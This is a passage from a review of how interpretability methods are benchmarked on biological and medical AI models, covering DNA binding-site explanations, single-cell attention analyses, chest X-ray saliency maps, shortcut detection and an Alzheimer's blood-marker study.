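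With NTv3, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF. The median was between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, although MAX was supposed to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, most scores were close to zero. Some of the weaker results may be due to models that classified the sequences poorly, which left little for the methods to explain. DNABERT-2, for instance, classified only 58.7% of the MAX sequences correctly.

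### The chance level of motif overlap

An explanation that highlights a random window will sometimes hit the site. Han and Kim give the average overlap for a window placed anywhere in a sequence of N letters as

π₀ = L / (N − L + 1)

The sequences in the audit have 512 letters, so chance is 0.038 for the 19-letter sites of CTCF and 0.020 for the 10-letter sites of MAX. Across 268 transcription factors it ranges from 0.012 to 0.043. The real chance level is higher, because researchers usually centre each sequence on the ChIP-seq signal, and a method that always highlights the middle will often be right. Han and Kim therefore also estimate a chance level π from where the sites actually lie, and correct the overlap s with

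corrected score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

This is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect overlap. They applied it to integrated gradients on their own versions of the models.

| Factor | Role in the audit | Site length | Mean overlap | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Positive control | 19 | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 11 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
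| MAX | Positive control | 10 | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | Composition | 15 | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | Composition | 15 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

The preprint is inconsistent about whether these overlaps come from Han and Kim's models or from a figure in the audit. Han and Kim's repeated training runs gave similar values, which suggests that the overlaps come from their models.

Han and Kim argue that the correction overturns the audit's grouping of the factors, because GATA1, the supposedly difficult case, ranks second. But GATA1 also ranks second before the correction, and it did better than in the audit mainly because Han and Kim measured it on different models. The ratios they report for the audit's own figure imply raw overlaps of about 0.59 for CTCF, 0.31 for MAX and 0.29 for GATA1. All three factors look equally successful when these overlaps are divided by chance, at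 13 to 15 times the chance level, but with the correction formula GATA1 stays next to MAX at about half the score of CTCF.

GATA1's position is also unstable. Han and Kim trained the GATA1 model five times, and the corrected score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A benchmark that compares factors or models therefore needs several training runs for each.

The correction matters most for SP1 and TBP, where the explanations located the binding site no better than a method that ignored the sequence would have.

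### Models that don't need the motif

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the composition of the surrounding DNA confounds the explanations for SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim think that the models themselves rely on composition, in which case an accurate explanation should not highlight the motif.

They support this with a simple classifier that only counts short fragments of the sequence, wherever they occur. Its AUROC was within 0.10 of the full model's for SP1 and TBP, but 0.32 lower for CTCF. So a model can do fairly well on SP1 and TBP without finding any particular site.

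The models also scored random DNA sequences. The TBP model gave these 0.983 on average, compared with 0.745 for real binding regions, and the SP1 model gave them 0.946, compared with 0.917. The MAX model scored random sequences almost as high as real ones (0.861 and 0.873), but its explanations found the motif far more often than chance. Random DNA is unlike anything in the training data, so a high score for it is only a warning sign.

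Deletion tests provide better evidence. For both SP1 and TBP, masking the letters that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by at least one standard deviation more than masking random letters did. The explanations apparently highlighted something other than the motif that the models use. They resemble the scanner model's map highlighting the corner mark, a map that is faithful to the model but biologically incorrect.

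The composition test also had a design flaw. SP1 and TBP were supposed to represent opposite kinds of DNA, but G and C make up 58.0% of the letters in the SP1 sequences and 58.2% in the TBP sequences. TBP's motif is rich in A and T, but the 512 letters around it usually aren't.

Before computing any explanation, a tester can check whether the model uses the motif. Han and Kim replaced the motif with other letters of similar composition, did the same to an unrelated stretch of equal length, and compared the two drops in the model's score. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) describes global importance analysis, a related technique that measures a pattern's average effect on the prediction across many background sequences. If the motif makes no difference in either test, poor overlap between the explanation and the motif isn't evidence against the interpretability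 method.

### Deletion tests on DNA

In the audit's deletion tests, which replaced letters with N, integrated gradients had the best scores for most factors on NTv3, although in silico mutagenesis produced the steepest fall in the prediction for CTCF. The methods differed mostly within the first 20 to 50 masked letters. For SP1 and TBP, all the methods had deletion areas close to 1, so the prediction barely fell for much of the test. A model that recognises composition would behave this way, because composition is spread over the whole sequence.

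Deletion tests rely on a fully masked sequence getting a low score. Han and Kim's MAX model scored it at 0.032, but their CTCF model gave it 0.596, above the threshold for predicting a binding site. As they masked more of the CTCF sequences, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555, rose to 0.767 with a quarter of the letters masked, and ended at 0.596. The area under such a curve doesn't measure faithfulness. The explanations recovered CTCF's motif more reliably than any other factor's, so a benchmark that used only the deletion test would have rejected the best explanations.

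DNABERT-2 has a further problem because it splits DNA into chunks of several letters. Masking 50 letters breaks up many of these chunks and increases their number from about 112 to 186, so the prediction may change just because the sequence is split differently. HyenaDNA takes one letter at a time and is unaffected. Han and Kim cite a study by Kurth and colleagues that handled this by masking whole chunks in DNABERT-2 and single letters in a convolutional network, with the same number of letters masked in both.

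Researchers can also test explanations with naturally occurring mutations. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) judged seven attribution methods by the effects of single-letter mutations on models that predict where a cell starts to translate RNA into protein. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best. It identified the Kozak sequence, a known signal around the start site, and the harmful effect of premature stop signals.

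*A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models* tested models on 369 datasets from ATAC-seq, an experiment that finds accessible stretches of DNA, and concluded that different interpretability methods suit different situations. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore isn't necessarily the best choice for genomics in general.

### Guidelines and the objections to them

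Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines in three tiers. The cheapest tier, which they consider mandatory, asks researchers to:

- use at least three methods of different kinds and report how well they agree;
- compare the explanations with random scores, and consider shuffled sequences as well;
- choose numerical criteria before looking at the explanations;
- report results for all test sequences instead of selected examples.

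The middle tier adds deletion tests with a random baseline and separate results for conditions such as confident and uncertain predictions. The most expensive tier is laboratory work with proper controls.

Although some researchers consider them unnecessary, genomics benchmarks address gaps in other ways of checking explanations. Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients have mathematical guarantees, for instance that the scores add up to the change in the prediction, but this doesn't show whether the highlighted letters matter in a cell. Biologists who inspect the maps tend to notice those that match their expectations, and by eye they can mistake a highlighted region close to the binding site for the site itself. General benchmarks for interpretability methods don't cover problems specific to DNA, such as short motifs in long sequences. Laboratory tests are too expensive to cover more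 than a few cases, and researchers tend to choose the most promising ones.

Most of this advice is sensible, though Zhou and colleagues didn't follow all of it. As Han and Kim observe, the audit reports its overlap scores without the random baseline that the second guideline requires. The advice to stop when methods strongly disagree seems too strict. All five methods located the CTCF motif reasonably well on NTv3, even though their rankings generally correlated weakly. Agreement on the few highest-ranked positions would be a better criterion.

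### Predicting which genes respond to a perturbation

The other task concerns gene networks. A single-author preprint by Kendiukhov reported that attention in scGPT and Geneformer does worse on this task than single-gene scores. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *BMC Genomics*, reports the same main numbers but makes a narrower claim. The preprint concluded that attention did not capture the causal regulation that researchers usually read into it. The journal version concludes only that attention adds nothing to predicting which genes respond to a perturbation.

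His main data came from a screen in which researchers repressed 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 K562 cells. For each repressed gene, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by the attention Geneformer places between each one and the repressed gene. The correct answers were the genes whose expression clearly changed after the repression. He repeated the analysis in RPE1 cells.

| Predictor | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
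|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the other gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, mean expression and dropout of the other gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Dropout is the share of cells in which the experiment detects no RNA from the gene. Dropout and the other two single-gene features don't depend on which gene the researchers repressed, so ranking genes by variance gives nearly the same order every time. Variance still reaches an AUROC of 0.88 because some genes change easily whatever happens to the cell, and because changes in highly expressed genes are easier to detect. Most of the score on this task therefore reflects how responsive each gene is, so a high AUROC is not evidence that a method has found which genes regulate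 which others.

In RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but variance beat both. Without the variance baseline, a paper could have reported that Geneformer had learned gene regulation. In another experiment, where researchers activated genes in K562 cells, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 versus 0.65).

Kendiukhov also matched each responding gene with five non-responding genes that had similar expression, variance and dropout. Attention still scored 0.609 in K562, but again added nothing to the single-gene features. The matching was probably imperfect, because if it had equalised those features, they could not have accounted for attention's score.

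A test may find nothing because it is insensitive, and the preprint had no decisive positive control. The journal version adds a simulation of 300 genes with planted regulation. Pair scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52 in this simulation, and by roughly zero when Kendiukhov shuffled the answers. This rules out a broken procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure would detect weak regulation in real cells, because he removed the differences in variance between the simulated genes, which also removed the strongest competing predictor.

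### Switching off attention heads

To find the attention heads associated with regulation, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of known pairs of transcription factors and target genes. When he switched off the top 50, the AUROC for perturbation targets went from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within the noise. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697.

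This evidence is weaker than it appears. The AUROC in these tests measures how well the attention scores rank genes, not whether the model's own predictions depend on those heads. Some of the tests may also have been unable to detect an effect. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13, and switching off every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. If Kendiukhov used the attention from layer 13 throughout, changes to later layers could not have affected the score, because layer 13 is computed before them.

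When Kendiukhov switched off the 20 heads in scGPT that best matched TRRUST, the AUROC for recovering known regulation fell by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08 on average, so the supposedly regulatory heads mattered about as much as any others.

### Recovering direct regulation

A gene can respond to a perturbation without being a direct target, because the effect may pass through other genes. A direct target may also barely respond if the cell compensates. The perturbation results therefore do not establish whether attention contains information about direct regulation. Kendiukhov finds that it contains some. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, attention in layer 13 distinguished those targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.717).

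He reports that scoring groups of similar cells separately improves the recovery of known regulation, raising F1 by a factor of up to 1.85. But the preprint's methods section describes correlations within each group rather than attention, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the model.

An AUROC of 0.5 is usually too low a baseline for this task. A few transcription factors have hundreds of known targets, so a score that favours well-connected genes will match many real pairs. A better control rewires the network so that every gene keeps its number of regulators and targets but has different partners. In one of Kendiukhov's analyses, the AUROC was 0.76 for the real network and 0.69 for rewired ones, so most of the apparent success came from favouring well-connected genes.

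Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, used the same control with attribution instead of attention. Because databases of real gene regulation are incomplete, they simulated cells from a 128-gene network they had designed. They trained a model based on scGPT to predict the effect of perturbing each gene, then used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each predicted change back to the perturbation.

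The attribution scores identified the direct targets about as well as the model's predicted expression changes did, so a biologist who already has the predictions would gain little from the attribution. The model also had larger errors over all genes than a baseline that always predicts the average response.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated a more realistic situation, in which an analyst knows only which of the six most strongly changed genes are direct targets. The attribution scores easily beat random targets and shuffled perturbations, which would count as proof in many papers, but they did not significantly beat the rewired networks. The scores favoured genes that change a lot and did not distinguish the ones that the disturbed gene controls directly.

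Attribution was more useful for judging the model's predictions. They tended to be more accurate when a larger share of the importance went to the perturbation itself (correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after allowing for simple properties of the predictions). If this also holds for real cells, a laboratory could use this share to decide which predictions to trust.

Attribution also worked better on an easier task, explaining how scGPT and another model, Cell2Sentence, recognise types of blood and brain cell. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it ranked known marker genes much higher than a ranking by expression level did. Differential expression between cell types, a standard way to find marker genes, would be a stronger baseline.

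Attention may be a particularly poor guide to what a model uses. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* compared gene rankings from a model of blood samples. The genes with the most attention tended to matter least when the researchers perturbed the input, with correlations as low as −0.57. The dataset was small, so the result needs replication.

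### Controls for a genomics benchmark

These studies suggest a fairly specific set of controls.

| What the control should establish | Binding sites | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires the mechanism | A classifier that counts short fragments does much worse than the model, and replacing the motif lowers the prediction | Variance, mean expression and dropout can't solve the task alone |
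| The score beats an uninformative explanation | Overlap of random windows, placed where sites usually lie | Scores on rewired networks |
| The explanation beats what scientists already use | Motif-discovery software on the same ChIP-seq data | Correlation, differential expression and the model's own predictions |
| The result is stable | Several training runs | Several cell types, with genes both repressed and activated |

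The tester should start with the first row, because it needs no explanations and can make computing them unnecessary. If the fragment counter nearly matches the model, as it did for SP1 and TBP, the tester should change the task. One option is to use shuffled copies of the bound sequences as negative examples. If the shuffle preserves the frequency of neighbouring pairs of letters, the model has to learn something about their order. But it may learn to recognise shuffled DNA instead of binding sites. In the benchmark on 369 ATAC-seq datasets, naturally inactive regions made better negative examples than synthetic sequences. A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on natural regions and keep the shuffled sequences as a separate test.

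The third row comes closest to measuring utility, and the audit has no entry in that row. A biologist who wants to find CTCF sites would search for the CTCF motif, which has been known for years. That search would probably score almost perfectly against UniBind's sites, because UniBind uses known motifs to locate them. A more useful task would give biologists ChIP-seq data for a factor whose motif they don't know, let half use the model's explanations and half use motif-discovery software, and test the proposed motifs in a binding experiment.

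## Building a test on disease classification

Disease classification has no close equivalent of the curated residues in Swiss-Prot or the large screens used in genomics. Radiologists can outline a tumour on a scan, but for many diseases nobody knows which changes in the blood or tissue cause the symptoms, so testers have no known mechanism to check an explanation against. Cohorts, the groups of people who take part in a study, also tend to be small. InterPLM drew 50,000 proteins from a public database, while the Alzheimer's study described below had blood from 106 people.

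The way hospitals collect data can also predict the label, as the corner mark did for the invented scanner model. In a blood study, for example, the team may collect patients' samples at a clinic and healthy volunteers' samples somewhere else.

Three tasks have answers that somebody can check.

| Task | Measure | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a visible lesion | Hit rate and overlap with radiologists' outlines | Other radiologists, and a fixed map of where the lesion usually lies |
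| Detect a planted or known shortcut | Share of faulty models caught, and share of clean models wrongly flagged | Error rates by hospital, and a classifier that sees only the suspected confounders |
| Extract a marker that works without the original model | AUROC in a new cohort, with its confidence interval | The same search without explanations, and existing tests for the disease |

### Locating a visible lesion

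*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXlocalize, the best-known benchmark of this kind. To make the answer key, two radiologists outlined ten types of finding on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely the two groups agreed.

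The benchmark has two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the two outlined areas (shared area divided by combined area). The hit rate is the share of findings for which the highest point of the map lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two can differ a lot. On one X-ray with fluid around the lungs, the map's overlap was 0.078, but its highest point was inside the radiologists' outline, so it counted as a hit.

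Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, and Grad-CAM generally did best. It weights the feature maps in a late layer of the network by their gradients and adds them up. The result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the whole X-ray. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap with the answer key was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). It did worst on lesions that were small or had complex shapes. For two findings that affect larger areas of lung, it overlapped with the answer key more than the radiologists did, but its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

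The maps could be poor even when the network classified well. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used something other than the device, or the map may have misrepresented what the network used. Saporta and colleagues point out that their design can't distinguish these explanations.

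They also found that maps overlapped better with the answer key when the network was more confident, and suggested that maps might be safer to use in those cases. But the analysis included false positives, which have no lesion to overlap with, so part of the correlation may just reflect that confident predictions are more often right.

Localisation benchmarks should also include a baseline map that is the same for every patient. The heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a fixed map of where radiologists usually mark an enlarged heart would score many hits. The same approach would miss most lung lesions, which can appear almost anywhere in the lungs. A method's hit rate is informative only if it is higher than the fixed map's for the same finding.

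### What recent localisation studies add

*XBench* (2025) found that newer models still localise small, diffuse or partly hidden lesions poorly. It tested seven vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, on 36 findings in 12,601 cases. Training on chest X-rays did improve localisation of large, well-defined findings.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reused the CheXlocalize images to test Grad-CAM on two networks trained at a different hospital. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The hit rate varied widely by finding. For the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining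 at two hospitals in Hanoi.

The more useful part of their study asks whether the maps can warn a hospital about wrong predictions. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings that the networks reported were false, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable. Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map with one number:

enrichment = (share of the map's importance inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

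An enrichment of 1 means the importance is spread evenly over the image, and a higher value means it is concentrated on the chest. Enrichment was compared with the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold for reporting a finding. Each AUROC below is the probability that a correct positive finding scores higher than a false one.

| Test site (convolutional network) | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change when enrichment is added to a confidence-based detector |
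|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment predicted errors only in Hanoi, and adding it to the detector made the detector worse there. This happened because Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the detector at the training hospital, where predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, whereas in Hanoi they were less often wrong. Across both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment.

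Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Within a typical finding, enrichment was close to chance at both the training hospital (0.51) and Hanoi (0.53). Pooling all findings in a benchmark can therefore make a map appear to detect errors when it mostly indicates which finding the network reported.

The result is strong evidence against using this particular number as a warning, but enrichment is a crude summary. It treats the whole chest as the right place to look, so it could expose a network that relies on a mark in the corner but not one that mistakes a rib for a tumour. The maps of correct and false findings had almost the same median enrichment. A finer measure might do better, though Grad-CAM has a further limitation on this type of network. If M(u, v) is the full map before the negative values are removed, z the score for the finding, b a constant and HW the number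 of cells in the map, then

Σ M(u, v) = HW · (z − b)

The map shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image. The total of that evidence adds no information beyond the score, so only its location could.

Researchers can also train a network to produce better-looking maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Their training procedure, which did not use the tumours' outlines, rewarded the network when the map of a cropped or flipped scan matched the map of the original after the same crop or flip.

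| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point of the map inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's importance inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The maps highlighted areas closer to the tumours, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps described the network better. These tests compare two different networks, so some of the difference in results may come from how each network responds to damaged images. Akter and colleagues also used a single random seed.

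The dataset may be the larger problem. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in these scans can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the choice of brain slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate even though their maps pointed at the tumour less than 13% of the time. A network that had learned to recognise the slice would produce this pattern, and a map that showed more faithfully what that network used would point at the tumour less often. Localisation scores are safe to use only after the tester has shown that the network needs the lesion, for example by covering it and checking that the prediction changes.

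### Detecting a shortcut

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the detectors could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned.

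DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in publications, with 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on images from elsewhere. For the second dataset, they chose two collections from a single region, which they expected to be safer. The AUROC fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70. The two networks lost 47% and 60% of their performance above the chance level of 0.5.

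A fall like this could happen even if the network didn't use a shortcut, because the images from elsewhere might have been harder to classify. Some infected people's lungs might have looked normal, for instance. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and they also tried simpler networks, but the gap remained.

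They then looked for the shortcut using attribution maps and generative models. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the generative models redrew uninfected patients' X-rays to look infected, they made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but also changed the letters.

Neither result shows how much the network relied on the letters. Clark and colleagues found that several attribution methods highlight a watermark even when the network has no reason to use it. DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the letters between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient, and comparing the effect with swapping random patches of the same size. In their example, the infected patient's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37 on a log-odds scale, a much larger change than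 random patches caused. But in probabilities this is a fall from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network still classified the patient as infected, using other cues besides the letters.

It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. The test on outside images had already shown that something was wrong, and anyone could have worked out from the description of the second dataset that the source of an X-ray predicts its label perfectly. The maps helped by suggesting specific cues that a team could test and perhaps crop out.

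DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Tests at other hospitals are not enough, they argue, because some shortcuts work everywhere. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on a patient's sex will seem to generalise. They are right about this limit, but a heat map might miss the shortcut too, since signs of a person's sex are spread over much of an X-ray. Comparing the network with a classifier that uses only age and sex would be an easier way to find it.

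A benchmark could turn the COVID-19 study into a planted-shortcut test, with the source of the X-rays as the shortcut. Participants would have to flag the faulty network and name the cue it uses. A correct answer would have to pass the swap test, meaning that editing the named cue changes the network's output more than editing random patches does. Some planted shortcuts should affect the whole image, such as a slight difference in sharpness between two machines, because a heat map has no single region to highlight for these.

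### Extracting a marker: the Alzheimer's study

The most ambitious task is to learn something from a model that doctors could then use without running the model. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt by two companies. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its partner, Prima Mente, develops AI models for brain diseases.

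Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and learned from human DNA and its methylation, chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente built a classifier on top of Pleiades that predicts from the fragments in a blood sample whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente trained the classifier on 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease, and tested it on an independent set of 25 people from the OPTIMA cohort.

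Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

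There is a plausible biological reason for length to matter. In cells, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which protect it when the cell dies. Fragments are therefore typically about 167 letters long, enough for one spool and the linking stretch beside it. Goodfire found that Pleiades arranges fragments by length along a U-shaped curve, with unusual curvature near 167. But Goodfire's report describes this curvature as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so it is hard to know what this finding adds.

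The team then predicted the diagnosis without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 features that the procedure chose in at least 90 of them. It fitted a logistic regression to these features, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of the diagnosis. The team did the same with measures of methylation and with estimates of which types of cell the DNA came from.

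| Features in the simple classifier | AUROC in the 25 OPTIMA participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If these results hold up, they would reach the fifth of Kendiukhov's six levels, a result that works without the model. The companies present the study as an early proof of concept.

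### What 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length lies just above 0.5, so the marker probably does better than chance in this cohort. Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than methylation, but the data doesn't establish this. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, so both markers could have a true AUROC of 0.70, for example.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference either, and the better method is to compute an interval for the difference itself. The standard error of each AUROC is roughly the width of its interval divided by 3.92, which gives 0.10 for fragment length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors were independent, the difference would be

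0.78 − 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.13²) = 0.23 ± 0.32

or anything from −0.09 to 0.55. The errors are probably not independent, because both classifiers diagnosed the same 25 people. If people who are hard to diagnose with one marker are also hard to diagnose with the other, the true interval is narrower. It would exclude zero if the correlation between the errors were above about 0.5. The team could settle this by resampling the 25 people and recalculating both AUROCs each time.

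The gain from combining the markers is even less certain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. That is more than the combined classifier's lead of 0.06 over fragment length alone.

Adding more people would narrow the intervals only slowly, because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Reducing the width for fragment length from 0.39 to 0.10 would require a sample of about 380 people.

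Searching through 2,478 candidates also risks finding some that separate the groups by chance. Even if fragment length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's, about 25 would separate 40 patients from 41 healthy people with an AUROC of at least 0.67 in one direction or the other. Choosing features that reappear in 90% of resamples doesn't remove these chance results, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Testing on the OPTIMA cohort does protect against them, so only the OPTIMA results count as evidence.

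The team also applied its final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a marker that failed to transfer to a third dataset would give the same result. As a positive control, the test needs blood samples from Alzheimer's patients processed in the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples.

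### What a team without interpretability would have tried

Researchers have used patterns of DNA fragments, including their length, to detect cancer since at least 2019, as Goodfire acknowledges. The team drew on that work when it chose its seven measures, but applying them systematically to Alzheimer's was new.

A laboratory that studies DNA in blood would have only a few obvious types of feature to try, including length, methylation and cell type. Once it had the sequencing data, it could run the same selection procedure on each type. The comparison in the table above would have pointed to fragment length even without Pleiades or an SAE. A team with Pleiades could have shuffled the fragment lengths and seen the accuracy fall.

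The companies could reply that nobody had done this. Most researchers were looking at methylation, and the SAE features changed what the team tried first. Goodfire calls this hypothesis triage, a reasonable description of how explanations might help. An organiser could test it by giving the data from the 81 people to several teams, providing only half the teams with the explanations, and recording how long each team took to try fragment length and how well its final marker performed in a new cohort.

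The study is the companies' own report, and Goodfire uses the result to advertise its platform. But the companies acknowledge that the training data came from a single cohort with limited diversity, that the intervals are wide, and that they can't yet tell whether fragment length reflects the disease or the way the samples were collected. For example, blood that stands for hours before processing can pick up longer DNA from bursting white cells, so a difference in waiting time between patients' and volunteers' samples could look like a marker of the disease.

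According to the report, validation in larger cohorts is under way. Goodfire's customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, adds that experiments are testing the markers and that a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have published these results by early October 2026. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 British sites. That study might eventually provide a large enough sample.

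A doctor would also compare the marker with existing blood tests. According to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026), the FDA had cleared no blood tests for Alzheimer's before May 2025 and four by September 2026. The first measures the ratio of two proteins linked to the disease, pTau217 and beta-amyloid. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a "success rate" of 89%, and 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau217. Without the figure for the protein markers alone, we can't tell whether adding Pleiades improved the result.

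### Networks wired to known pathways

Some researchers build known biology into the network to try to avoid having to work out what its features mean biologically. P-NET, for example, has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways (groups of genes that work together), and its connections follow a database of known relationships. Its developers trained it on genetic data from 1,013 men with prostate cancer to distinguish cancers that had spread from those that hadn't, and used DeepLIFT to rank the units by importance.

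A unit called "androgen signalling" is easier to read than feature 7,412 of an SAE, but the name doesn't guarantee that the unit's score is meaningful. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well. Many units kept similar scores, but others' scores changed considerably, and in two of the layers the unit that ranked first in the published network usually came second. In DTox, another network of this type, correlations between the scores from pairs of training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some runs almost reversed the ranking of others.

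Averaging over many runs reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct a bias that is the same in every run. Well-connected units receive information from many genes and can score highly whatever the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias with two controls:

- They replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs that all predicted the label perfectly. Since every input was equally informative, any difference in importance between units had to come from the wiring.
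- They shuffled the patients' labels, so that the network had nothing real to learn. The importance scores were still similar from run to run, and their correlation with the scores from the real labels was 0.48.

They then compared each unit's real score with its score under shuffled labels. AR, the androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, remained much more important than expected from the network's connections alone, but TP53, a well-known cancer gene with many connections, did not.

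The correction also made the results more specific to each cancer. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The original importance scores correlated between cancers at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each ranking came from the network's wiring. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Noise may explain some of this drop, because comparing two uncertain scores gives a more uncertain one. The correction could also hide a gene that is both well connected and important, as may be the case for TP53.

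These controls were rare when the study appeared. Of 25 similar models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* describes a related habit of citing an explanation's match with known biology as evidence that the model is plausible. Such a match is particularly weak evidence for P-NET, because known biology determined the wiring and the wiring influences the scores.

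### Checks for a disease task

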